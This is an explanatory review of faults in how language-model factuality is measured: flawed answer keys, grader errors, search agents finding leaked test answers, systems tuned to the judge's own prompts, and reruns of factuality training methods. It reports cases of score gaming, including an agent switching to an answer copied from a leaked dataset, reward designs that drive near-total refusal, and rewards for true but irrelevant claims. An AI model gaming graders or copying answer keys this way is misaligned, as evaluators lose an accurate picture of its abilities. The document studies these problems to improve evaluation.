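### Contradictions in Wikipedia

Many answer keys, including SimpleQA's, depend on Wikipedia. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), WikiChat's first author, Sina Semnani, and colleagues at Stanford estimated how often Wikipedia contradicts itself. For example, one article says the architect Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936, but his own article gives a birth date in 1902, which makes the correct age 34.

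The researchers split articles from the English Wikipedia of November 2024 into short facts and drew a random sample of 700. Their software, CLAIRE, uses a language model to search the rest of Wikipedia for passages that contradict a fact. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed the contradiction for 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval: 1.6% to 5.0%).

Semnani and colleagues describe the 3.3% as a lower bound because people checked only the facts CLAIRE flagged, so any contradictions among the other 656 went uncounted. CLAIRE probably missed some, since it classified only 69% of facts correctly on a separate, harder test. However, the 3.3% is an estimate from a sample, so "at least 1.6%" would be the safer claim.

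The 3.3% figure is also a lower bound on contradictions, not on false statements. When two passages conflict, the sampled one may be correct, and sometimes the passages just use different definitions. A false statement that no other article contradicts isn't counted. The error rate of an answer key taken from Wikipedia could therefore be higher or lower than 3.3%.

Short factual questions may be especially exposed to these conflicts. In the team's larger collection of contradictions, 55% concerned numbers, and 23% were differences of a single unit, often in a date. Almost half of SimpleQA's answers are dates or other numbers.

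The researchers also applied their method to two public datasets based on Wikipedia. AmbigQA is meant to give each question a single answer, but 4.0% of its examples contradict something else in Wikipedia. Each claim in FEVEROUS is labeled according to whether Wikipedia supports or refutes it. Of the claims labeled "supports", 7.3% conflict with another passage, so an annotator who had opened a different article could have chosen the opposite label.

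### Wrong and debatable labels

The tests used to evaluate automatic graders have faulty keys too. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) audited 1,749 examples from 14 datasets. Each example has a document, a statement and a label for whether the document supports the statement (faithfulness), not whether the statement is true (factuality).

Checking every example by hand would have taken too long, at about four minutes each, so the researchers had four language models judge the examples and looked for cases where at least one model disagreed with the label. Three LLM judges then examined the models' reasoning, and people reviewed the 344 cases in which all three found it sound. The human reviewers judged 117 labels wrong (6.7% of the full set) and 159 debatable (9.1%). The models were mistaken in the other 68 cases.

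The verdict on one debatable statement depended on whether the reader knew that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. In the first round, two human reviewers gave matching verdicts on only 52% of the cases.

Correcting the wrong labels and removing the debatable examples raised the scores of all nine models by 8 to 13 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first, but MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, fell from second to fifth. A team choosing a grader from the original results might have picked MiniCheck over larger models that score higher on the corrected set.

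This audit could favour language models, because it looked for errors only where one of four models disagreed with the label. If all four made the same mistake as the original annotator, nobody reviewed it, so the 6.7% is best read as a minimum. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the comparison to reduce the bias, but the remaining large models may make similar mistakes.

### Answers that go out of date

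SimpleQA's builders tried to avoid questions whose answers change over time, but older tests contain many. The answer key to SelfAware, a 2023 test, gives China as the most populous country, although India has since overtaken it. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for outdated answers in SelfAware and four other tests.

One audit used a language model to pick out time-sensitive questions, whose share ranged from 2% in TriviaQA to 20% in TruthfulQA. In July 2025, the audit's software searched the web for current answers and compared them with the answer keys. The share of time-sensitive questions with an outdated answer ranged from 24% in Natural Questions to 64% in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

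Outdated answers make up a much smaller share of each test as a whole. A peer reviewer of Jiang and colleagues' paper multiplied the two percentages for each test and got 0.8% for TriviaQA, 8.8% for BoolQ and figures in between for the others. The researchers replied that outdated keys affect only time-sensitive questions, so the problem should be measured on those questions. That is reasonable for studying how models handle changing facts, but the reviewer's percentages are more useful for judging a score on the whole test.

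Both sets of figures are rough. Human reviewers found only about 90% of the search results accurate, so some of the keys counted as outdated may be correct. The results for GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions also look inconsistent. It supposedly lost marks for up-to-date answers on 24.1% of the time-sensitive questions, though only 24.2% had an outdated key. That would mean it gave the current answer to nearly every question with an outdated key, yet its answers matched current facts on just 37% of the time-sensitive questions overall. A likely cause is that an LLM judge compared each pair of answers separately and gave inconsistent verdicts. The penalty for up-to-date answers is therefore probably smaller than the paper reports.

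Outdated passages in BoolQ also led a model towards outdated answers, which were scored as correct. Each question comes with a passage. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B matched current facts more often than it matched the answer key, by 2.7 percentage points. With the passage, it matched the key more often, by 12.2 points.

### Wrong answers counted as abstentions

Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *KoSimpleQA*, adapted SimpleQA's method to Korean culture and found a fault in its grading instructions. The grader often marked wrong answers as "not attempted". For example, when asked for a painter's courtesy name, one model named the wrong painter and gave no courtesy name, and the grader recorded this as an abstention. It did the same with some unintelligible responses and with false claims that no clear records existed.

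Recording wrong answers as abstentions doesn't affect accuracy over all questions, but it raises accuracy over attempted questions. It also makes the model appear better at abstaining when it would otherwise answer incorrectly. Suppose a model answers 34 of 100 questions correctly and 66 incorrectly, and the grader records 16 of the wrong answers as abstentions. Accuracy over attempted questions rises from 34% to 40%, and F1 rises from 34 to 37.

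Ko and colleagues added examples of these failures to the grading instructions. The grader's agreement with human experts on whether a response was "incorrect" or "not attempted" rose from 75% to 98%. They measured this on only one model's responses, so the improvement could differ for other models. Wei and colleagues had found just two disagreements when they read 300 of the original grader's grades, perhaps because their models made fewer errors of this kind.

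The Korean project also shows how much a second annotator can miss. Annotators from a second company rejected 338 of the 1,501 draft questions. Experts then checked the remaining questions for typing errors, ambiguity and answers that could change, and rejected another 226, or 19%. SimpleQA had a similar check by a second annotator, but its paper describes no expert review of every question.

Like Google, the Korean company Naver leads a test that it helped to create. Its HCX SEED-14B ranked first among the open models compared on that test, but eighth on the English SimpleQA. This difference is plausible, because a model trained on more Korean text should do better on Korean culture. One of the four models used to select difficult questions was also Naver's own, which makes it less likely that the selection favoured the company.

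Google and Naver now use different rules for some refusals. Google counts "I cannot find any information" as an abstention, while Naver counts a false claim that no records exist as a wrong answer. Penalising the second response can be justified because it makes a claim about the world. But models often phrase refusals in ways that fall between the two, and the same response could lower a model's F1 on one test but not the other.

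## Tests in which the system can reach the evaluator's source or answer key

Even an accurate answer key can produce a misleading score if the system being tested has access to it. Developers can build a published key, or the LLM judge's published instructions, into the system. A system with web search can also come across the test's questions and answers during the test.

### What a system gains from the judge's prompts and the key

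In research on search systems, nuggets are the facts that a complete report should contain. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a RAG system gains from knowing the nuggets or the judge's prompts in advance.

The researchers used 19 report requests from the 2024 round of TREC, an annual series of shared tests for search systems. For each request, human assessors read relevant documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi. Without help from a language model, they then wrote 10 to 20 "nuggets", each a question with its correct answers. One request concerned lawsuits over Bayer's weedkiller Roundup, and one of its nuggets was how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay the plaintiff Dewayne Johnson.

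An LLM judge called Auto-ARGUE graded the reports. It checks whether each sentence answers any nuggets and whether the cited document supports the sentence. The main scores are nugget recall (the share of nuggets the report covers) and citation support (the share of citations that support their sentences).

The team built the system under test, Crucible, which works much like the judge. It predicts which nuggets a report should cover, finds documents, extracts sentences that address those nuggets and assembles them into a report with citations. Crucible and the judge run on the same Llama model.

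In some versions, Crucible ran the judge's own prompts on its draft sentences and discarded the sentences that failed. Filtering on citations raised citation support by 18% to 20%. Filtering on nuggets mostly lowered nugget recall, since a filter can only remove material. In another version, the researchers replaced Crucible's guessed nuggets with the assessors' own, and recall rose by 44% to 59%. These percentages are relative, so a recall of 0.60 would rise to between 0.86 and 0.95. With both the assessors' nuggets and the judge's prompts, Crucible scored 0.97 to 0.99 on recall, citation support and two other measures.

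A bug left the system message out of Crucible's sentence-extraction prompts in these runs. The researchers posted updated results in an online appendix, so the paper's percentages are best read as approximate.

Few developers will have the exact key, but a system may be able to guess part of it. Crucible generated the nugget about Dewayne Johnson by itself. Guessing should be easier when a language model also wrote the key, which is increasingly common because writing nuggets by hand is slow.

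*DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the Crucible experiment, found signs of this at TREC 2025. Language models wrote nuggets for a task with 59 competing systems, ten of which used Crucible with Llama. When Llama also wrote the nuggets, those ten systems scored much higher than they would have with human-written nuggets. The ranking of all 59 systems based on Llama's nuggets agreed poorly with the ranking based on human-written ones, with a Kendall's tau of 0.32, compared with 0.73 for nuggets from Anthropic's Claude.

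Some of that difference may come from quality, because Llama's nuggets were also less tailored to the person making each request. When people both wrote the nuggets and did the grading, the two automatic keys matched the human ranking equally well, with a tau of 0.51. Claude's key was still better at ordering the top systems. Li and colleagues expect that a version of Crucible running on Claude would benefit from Claude's nuggets in the same way.

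### When the system runs the judge's checks first

A gain from using the judge's prompts can be partly real, because a filter that removes unsupported sentences improves a report wherever the filter came from. Suppose a system drafts 100 sentences with citations, and the cited documents support 80 of them. The judge accepts 90% of the supported sentences (72) and 30% of the unsupported ones (6), so the system scores 78%.

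If the system runs the same judge beforehand and keeps only those 78 sentences, its score rises by 22 points to 100%, provided the judge repeats its verdicts. The true share of supported sentences rises by only 12 points, from 80% to 92% (72 of 78), and the judge can't detect the six unsupported sentences that remain.

Results from TREC 2025 fit this pattern. On a track where Auto-ARGUE checked the citations, the citation filter raised the team's citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and its different approaches all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. Scores varied much more on another track, where people checked the citations and the team's methods ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The two tracks had different tasks and scoring rules, however, so the gap between 0.99 and 0.80 doesn't measure the inflation. Measuring it would require people to grade the same reports that Auto-ARGUE graded.

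Dietz and colleagues also read two reports on the Roundup request, one from the basic system and one from the version with the prompts and the key. They disagreed about which contained more relevant facts. One of them trusted the second report's citations more, and the team recommends that other developers adopt the citation filter. They don't consider the near-perfect scores real achievements, and they recommend testing on platforms that keep the key hidden from developers. A team that adopts the filter will need a different grader to measure how much it helps.

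### Whether a judge favours its own model's answers

Crucible and its judge used the same model, so the judge might also have been lenient towards writing like its own. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) tested for this kind of favouritism in RAG systems by planting errors.

The test started with 300 questions and a set of passages that answered each one. For each question, a language model changed one fact in every passage that stated it. For example, a 48% rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games in the United States in Caitlin Clark's first season became 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered the questions from the altered passages. The same three models then judged all the answers against the original passages, without being told what had changed. The main analysis covers the 275 questions for which the alteration passed every quality check.

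In this design, the judges check answers against a different source from the one used to write them. An answer of 35% is faithful to the altered passages its author read, but the judges could see that it was wrong. They caught about 85% of the answers that simply followed the altered passages. If the judges had been given those passages instead, they would have had no reason to object.

Comparing how often each judge flags its own model's answers with how often it flags the others' would be misleading, because the answers differ. Grok declined to answer or said it had too little evidence 25% of the time, compared with 5% for GPT. Selvam and Ghosh therefore compared the three judges on the same answer. Let F be 1 if a judge flags an error and 0 if it doesn't. For each answer, they calculated

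difference = F(same model) − average F of the other two judges

A negative average would mean that judges flag their own model's answers less often than other judges do.

On answers that contained the planted error, the average difference was −0.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +1.7). The study therefore found no general leniency by models towards their own planted errors, and any that exists is probably below 3 points. Results varied by model. Gemini flagged its own errors 6 points more often than the other judges did, but it also caught the most errors in GPT's and Grok's answers, so it was probably the strictest judge overall.

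Judges did flag their own model's answers less often than other models' answers when the planted error had been avoided. The difference was −4.3 points, with a confidence interval from −6.6 to −2.0. This may not mean that judges raise fewer false alarms about their own model, because most of the 25 flags that a human reviewer examined were justified: 22 identified some other real error, 2 concerned answers that the researchers' software had labelled wrongly, and 1 was unclear. In one case, GPT avoided the planted error but credited the US Securities and Exchange Commission with an accounting change that the passages attribute to a different body.

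Selvam and Ghosh attribute the gap to a mismatch between the labels, which record only the planted error, and the judges' task, which was to flag any error. They conclude that the gap does not show self-leniency. The mismatch explains why the flags were not false alarms, but it doesn't fully explain why judges raised fewer of them about their own model. If the other judges' flags were right, the model's own judge missed some real errors. The reviewer found no missed errors in 31 unflagged cases, but with a sample that small, the miss rate could still be up to 10%. The judges may also differ in how they treat refusals, which were much more common from some models than from others.

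The evidence against broad favouritism is therefore good for planted errors but weaker for other kinds. Selvam and Ghosh also cite an earlier study of fact-based RAG answers that found no significant self-preference. Other researchers have found self-preference when judges choose the response they prefer from a pair, a task where style can matter more. Crucible's gains don't depend on favouritism, because a system that runs the judge's checks in advance will keep whatever the judge accepts, whichever model wrote it.

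### Test questions and answers in search logs

A system with web search can find an answer key without help from its developers. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) gave this problem its name. The study examined three search agents from Perplexity, which are models that decide what to search for and which pages to use. The researchers looked for copies of each test on Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets, and counted a question as contaminated if the agent had retrieved such a copy.

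This happened for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from experts, and for 2% to 4% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. The rate for SimpleQA was about 1%. In one log, the agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copy of the dataset and switched to it. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

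Checking one website misses copies elsewhere, and a page that mentions a test may not contain its answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore distinguish three grades of contamination:

| Grade | What the search turns up | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A web address that points to a dataset or exam site | They compare addresses with a list of sites and keywords |
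| Question context | A page with the question's wording or source passage, but no answer | They measure the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question |
| Explicit answer | A page with both the question and its correct answer | An LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the page |

The detector for explicit answers is fairly reliable. On 160 questions that people also checked, it found 83% of the cases and had no false positives. On another test, people agreed with 95% of its detections. The metadata check is much cruder. Its keywords include "test", "question" and "quiz", so the address of an ordinary page about a blood test could trigger it.

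Wang and colleagues chose medical tests because exam-preparation sites, forums and flashcard collections reproduce many of the questions. They ran most of their experiments with Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba that records every search and page visit. The table, calculated from their counts, gives the share of questions with each grade of contamination. A question can appear in more than one column. HLE-149 is a set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

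| Test | Questions | Metadata | Question context | Explicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74% | 14% | 24% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 30% | 3% | 8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 32% | 4% | 3% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 32% | 2% | 3% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 41% | Under 1% | 1% |

MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, has been public since 2022. Explicit answers were much rarer for the tests released in 2025, but all of those tests still had the problem.

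### How much the leaks raise scores

Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate performance by up to 4%. This matches their result for HLE-149, on which the agent scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on the questions without metadata contamination. The agent found an explicit answer to only 3 of the 149 questions and got all three right, so copied answers added at most 2 points to its overall score. The rest of the gap could easily be chance, because the comparison is between only 72 questions and 77.

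On two of the other tests, the questions without metadata contamination had the higher scores:

| Test | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, no metadata contamination |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 87.3% | 90.2% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| Medbullets | 76.2% | 74.4% |
| MedQA | 91.3% | 92.8% |
| HLE-149 | 24.8% | 20.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 40.6% | 37.6% |

The comparison assumes that contaminated and clean questions are equally hard, which is doubtful. An agent is likely to search for longer on a hard question, and each search is another chance to come across a suspicious address. Hard questions would then be more likely to count as contaminated, which would hide some of the benefit of the leaks.

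Explicit answers have a clearer effect. On MedMCQA, the agent answered about 95% of the questions correctly when it had found the answer and 85% when it hadn't. If the two groups were equally hard, the leaks raised its overall score by about 2.5 points. On MedQA, the agent's tentative answers were right 8% of the time just before it found an explicit answer and 90% of the time one turn later. The first figure is low partly because turns without a tentative answer count as wrong, but an increase this sharp is still good evidence of copying.

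How often an agent finds leaked answers doesn't reliably show how much they raise its score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without it, so the leaks could have added only a little.

Rerunning the same questions without the leaked pages avoids the problem of unequal difficulty. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the contaminated questions fell by about 15%. The rerun also showed an effect on GPQA that the simpler comparison had missed. Blocking Hugging Face lowered one agent's accuracy on the contaminated questions, even though the agents had done no better on those questions than on clean ones.

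A 15-point drop on 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam would lower the total score by about half a point. Han and colleagues argue that this matters on a test where small differences decide which model is called the best. But the drop is negligible compared with the gains from search itself, which roughly tripled one agent's score on that exam.

Blocking one site leaves copies on others, so the researchers also limited searches to pages from before each test's release. Scores fell on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, which suggests that later pages had helped, though some of those pages may have contained useful information unrelated to the test. Perplexity's date filter also depends on information that some pages lack. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues conclude in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) that such filters are not enough for a credible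 test of this kind.

### SimpleQA with search

Search makes SimpleQA easy even without leaked copies of the test. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran ten search systems from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI on the same 500 SimpleQA questions. All ten scored between 89% and 93%, with margins of error of about 2.5 points, so the scores barely distinguish the systems.

Every SimpleQA answer came from a web page, so a search system only has to find the answer on that page or another and copy it. The test therefore measures memory in a closed-book model but retrieval in a search system.

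A score near 90% shows that a system can find and read the right page, but it is weaker evidence that the system can recognise a wrong one, because the answer key came from the same web that the system searches. This is a milder form of same-source checking, since SimpleQA's builders required sources from more than one website.

Leaked copies barely raise these scores. In the logs that Han and colleagues examined, Perplexity's agents retrieved a copy for about 1% of SimpleQA questions, and accuracy on those was at most about 7 points higher than on the rest. The copies would therefore add less than a tenth of a point to the total score.

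A search tool limited to trusted sources can have the same advantage. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu, an agent that appears to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, on 100 MedQA questions and found no leaked answers. On 100 questions from PubMedQA, which are drawn from PubMed abstracts, they counted contamination in 65 (another passage in the paper gives the figure as 78%). Calling this contamination is debatable, because a medical search tool is meant to find the right abstract. But a high score on PubMedQA would not show how well Valyu handles questions that no single abstract answers.

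Search systems can score much lower on harder questions. Pham et al. report in *SealQA* that GPT-5 with tools reached only 43.2% on SEAL-0, a difficult question set, and that noisy search results can mislead even advanced models. SimpleQA also covers a small part of what people ask. In more than 24,000 conversations with search systems that Miroyan and colleagues collected, only 19% of the requests were for a simple fact.

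### Questions too recent to remember

The opposite problem arises when a test is meant to measure search but models already know many of the answers. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines this with BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions designed to require long, persistent browsing. Without search tools, six recent models each answered between 20% and 45% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts.

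The paper introduces 335 new questions about obscure events. Each depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the test's construction, and checkers discarded any question that they could answer from older pages. They also discarded questions that any of three people solved within 30 minutes. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, all 11 models scored lower than on BrowseComp, including these seven:

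| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

The abstract puts the drop at roughly 25 to 40 points, but for these models it ranges from 14 to 36. The models' order also changed, with DeepSeek v3.2 coming last of the 11 on BrowseComp but beating GLM 5.1 on the new questions. Across all the models, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With only 11 models, that difference is at most weak evidence.

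The new questions don't seem to be harder for people. A separate group of annotators solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, in similar amounts of time. This supports the paper's explanation that models had been recalling likely answers from memory and using search to confirm them. Search-time contamination could be another cause, because BrowseComp had been public for about a year and agents may have found some of its answers online. The study doesn't separate the two effects.

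In another experiment in the paper, the researchers gave six models a fixed collection of documents after removing every document that supported the correct answer. The models' average accuracy fell to 6%, from 26% with no search at all. Some of the remaining documents looked relevant but were not, which probably made the drop larger than it would be with an ordinary gap in coverage. Even so, a search system can be less accurate than a closed-book one on questions its source doesn't cover.

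Recent questions protect a test only temporarily. *LiveBrowseComp* is available on Hugging Face, so later agents could find it through search, and later models may learn the underlying facts in training. Its builders keep archived versions so that others can repeat the original tests, but testing new models fairly will require new questions.

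## Published gains rerun against a common baseline

Researchers usually report a new method's result as a gain over a baseline, so a weak baseline can make the method look good even when the questions and answer key are sound. Rerunning several methods against one baseline, with the same questions and grader, shows how much of each gain remains. Amatya, Setty and colleagues did this in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026) for five methods of training language models to make fewer false statements. The training alone took about 770 hours of processor time.

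### Ways a baseline can mislead

Readers can't check a gain over a baseline that isn't named. The paper on KnowRL, one of the five methods, names its starting models, but the released code has only a placeholder for the model's name. The code also sets a learning rate ten times the paper's, so a team that ran it as released would be testing a different method.

Comparing a new method with an outdated baseline credits the method with general progress in language models. Graders go out of date too. FLAME, another of the five, used as its judge a version of GPT-4 that is no longer available, so nobody can repeat that comparison exactly.

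A baseline can also have a poor prompt or poor settings. If developers spend weeks adjusting their own system and run the baseline once with its defaults, the gain partly reflects the extra tuning. For a retrieval system, the settings include how many documents the model receives and in what order. *Lost in the Evidence?* (2026) found that both significantly affect performance, and the effects vary with the topics, the quality of the search and the model.

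A baseline may have no access to the documents that the new system reads, as with GPT-4 in the WikiChat comparison. FAITH, a third method, ends by retrieving documents to correct the model's answers. The published gain averaged about 10 points with this stage and 1.2 points without it, so most of the gain probably came from retrieval rather than training.

Finally, the two scores may follow different grading rules. KnowRL's published accuracy on SimpleQA excludes questions the model declined. Amatya and colleagues ran the released model on 500 questions and got an improvement similar to the published one, from 2.0% to 5.7%. Before training, however, the model had declined 10% of the questions and answered 9 correctly. After training, it declined 93% and answered 2 correctly. Accuracy over all questions therefore fell from 1.8% to 0.4%, so comparing the 5.7% with another model's accuracy over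 all questions would be misleading.

### Why gains from different papers are not comparable

The five papers shared no starting model or test set and scored factuality in different ways, so a gain of 6 points in one may be worth more than a gain of 20 in another, even if each baseline is reasonable.

FLAME shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It adapts two training stages to favour factual answers: fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and preference training, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The scores below are claim precision on biographies, as a percentage.

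| Training | Published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.7 | 53.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning and preference training | 42.3 | 51.6 |
| FLAME's fine-tuning only | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| FLAME, both stages | 47.9 | 54.2 |

The published gain is 5.6 points over ordinary two-stage training. It would be 3.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning and −1.6 over FLAME's own first stage. In the rerun, the gains over the same three baselines are 2.6, 0.3 and −0.4 points. The two-stage baseline is a fair choice because developers would want to keep preference training, which makes models more helpful. But that baseline is also the least factual of the four models, which makes the gain look larger.

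Scores can differ between papers even for the same model and scoring method. Amatya and colleagues measured a precision of 35.8% on biographies for the untrained starting model of a method they call FactGRPO, while the method's original paper reported 25.9%. Regenerating the LongFact test set in 2026 changed an identical model's scores by about 19 points. Comparing new results with a baseline score copied from an earlier paper can therefore create a false gain or hide a real one.

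### The five methods in their original setups

The five methods reward different things:

- FLAME (2024) trains a model on its own answers to factual questions, then on pairs of answers ranked by claim precision.
- FactAlign (2024) labels whole responses and single sentences as good or bad according to the evidence, and trains the model towards the good ones.
- KnowRL (2026) rewards correct short answers, penalises wrong ones and also checks facts in the model's reasoning.
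- FactGRPO (2026) rewards long answers according to how many of their claims the evidence supports, with a small bonus for relevance.
- FAITH (2026) estimates whether the model knows an answer, adds the estimate to the prompt and rewards the model for answering or refusing accordingly.

Amatya and colleagues first followed each paper's own setup as closely as they could. None of the published results reproduced in full.

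| Method and measure | Published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, gain in biography precision over ordinary two-stage training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME, how often a judge found it more helpful than that baseline | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, gain in F1@100 after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model, SimpleQA accuracy excluding refusals | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO, biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
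| FactGRPO, precision on Alpaca-Fact instructions | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| FAITH without retrieval, average gain in precision on questions it classed as known | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Some of these failures are weak evidence against the method. The FactGRPO rerun had 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number. The FactAlign rerun left out a set of general training data, and the original paper had also found a small loss without those data. The best evidence in the study that one of the methods works comes from FactAlign's released model, which beat its starting model by 2.7 points when the researchers graded both together (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.2). It made about the same number of claims as the starting model, but fewer of them lacked support.

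KnowRL's results depended heavily on its settings. The reward is 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

When p is below two-thirds, this is less than the 1 point for refusing, so a model that maximised this reward would refuse nearly everything on a hard test. Four training runs ended with refusal rates of 97% to 100%. A fifth, which used the paper's settings and its preliminary fine-tuning stage, refused only 0.2% of the time. FAITH, by contrast, never or almost never refused on its four test sets, although it classed between 17% and 56% of the questions in each set as unknown.

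The researchers wrote to the developers of all five methods about differences between the papers and the released code. By the time of publication, only FAITH's developers had replied. They supplied data missing from their release and confirmed that they had lost one of the configuration files.

### One starting model, one grader and one set of tests

For the common comparison, Amatya and colleagues applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They tested each one on SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, biographies and Alpaca-Fact. GPT-4o graded the short answers, and a tool called VeriScore split the long answers into claims and checked each claim against ten web search results.

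| Model | SimpleQA correct | SimpleQA declined | TruthfulQA correct | Claims per biography | Biography precision | Alpaca-Fact precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% | 58.2% |
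| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% | 10.1% |

None of the methods gave a substantial gain. Only two improvements were statistically significant, and both appeared only after the researchers removed irrelevant claims from the biographies.

FAITH's precision on the remaining claims was 37%, compared with 28% for the untrained model. FAITH learns from short answers, and its biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. More than half of its responses to Alpaca-Fact instructions contained no checkable claim, and such responses score zero. Leaving them out would raise FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact from 10% to 78%, but its responses would be no more useful to a reader.

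The other was FactGRPO's gain in F1@K on biographies, from 0.325 to 0.342 when K, the target number of supported claims, was set at 20. The gain was no longer significant when K was 23.

The SimpleQA results show the effect of abstention. FLAME's accuracy on the questions it attempted was 21.5%, compared with 18.1% for the untrained model. But it attempted fewer questions and got 32 of 1,000 right, two fewer than the untrained model. FactGRPO got 52 right by attempting three times as many questions as the untrained model, but its accuracy on those attempts fell to 8.9%.

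### True claims that do not answer the question

VeriScore gives credit for any supported claim, even one unrelated to the prompt. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a FactGRPO model replied that it had no information about him. It then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named several famous designers.

FactGRPO's training encourages this. The main part of its reward is S/(1 + T), where T is the number of claims and S is the number with support. An answer with one claim scores 0.5 if that claim is supported, and an answer with 13 claims, all supported, scores 13/14, or 0.93, whether or not they concern the right person. The answer about garden designers scored 0.93. The bonus for relevance is at most 0.1, so adding it made little difference.

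Such claims appeared in 36% to 46% of the biographies from every method except FAITH. Removing them lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact. VeriScore can also credit a repeated claim more than once. In one FactAlign biography, it twice credited the claim that the subject was a community leader, because the two versions differed by a typing error.

### How much the grading changes the scores

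The choice of evidence source affected the scores more than any training method did. Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biography claims against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Precision fell by about 20 points for every model that wrote full answers. For the untrained model, it fell from 35% to 14%. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that web pages had supported, whereas other web pages supported nearly every claim that Wikipedia did.

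The ranking also changed. FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia, where FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. A team that used only Wikipedia as evidence could have reported a gain that disappears with a wider search. However, the Wikipedia check searched one article in 25-word passages, so it may have missed support that was spread over a longer passage or given in another article.

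Replacing GPT-4o as the judge with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, changed up to a third of the verdicts on TruthfulQA. The untrained model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.6%, and FLAME replaced FactAlign in first place. The large losses for FactGRPO and FAITH remained, so those losses don't depend on the judge. SimpleQA scores changed by less than half a point, probably because its answers are short and specific.

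If K is the median number of claims across all the models in a study, adding or removing a model changes every model's F1@K score. For the same biographies, the untrained model scored 0.442 with K at 5 and 0.331 with K at 29. Repeating the scoring also gives different results. When the researchers ran VeriScore twice, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses.

Two of the researchers checked VeriScore's verdicts by independently labelling 300 claims without seeing its labels. They agreed on 78% of the claims they both judged for web support, which shows that the task is hard for people too. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so about a third of its rejections were wrong. If those rates held for all of the untrained model's biography claims, its precision would be roughly 57% instead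 of 35%. The audit included only 50 claims from each model, too few to show whether wrong rejections affected some models more than others.

The relevance filter was also too strict. The annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, so the drops of 4 to 15 points exaggerate the problem of irrelevant claims.

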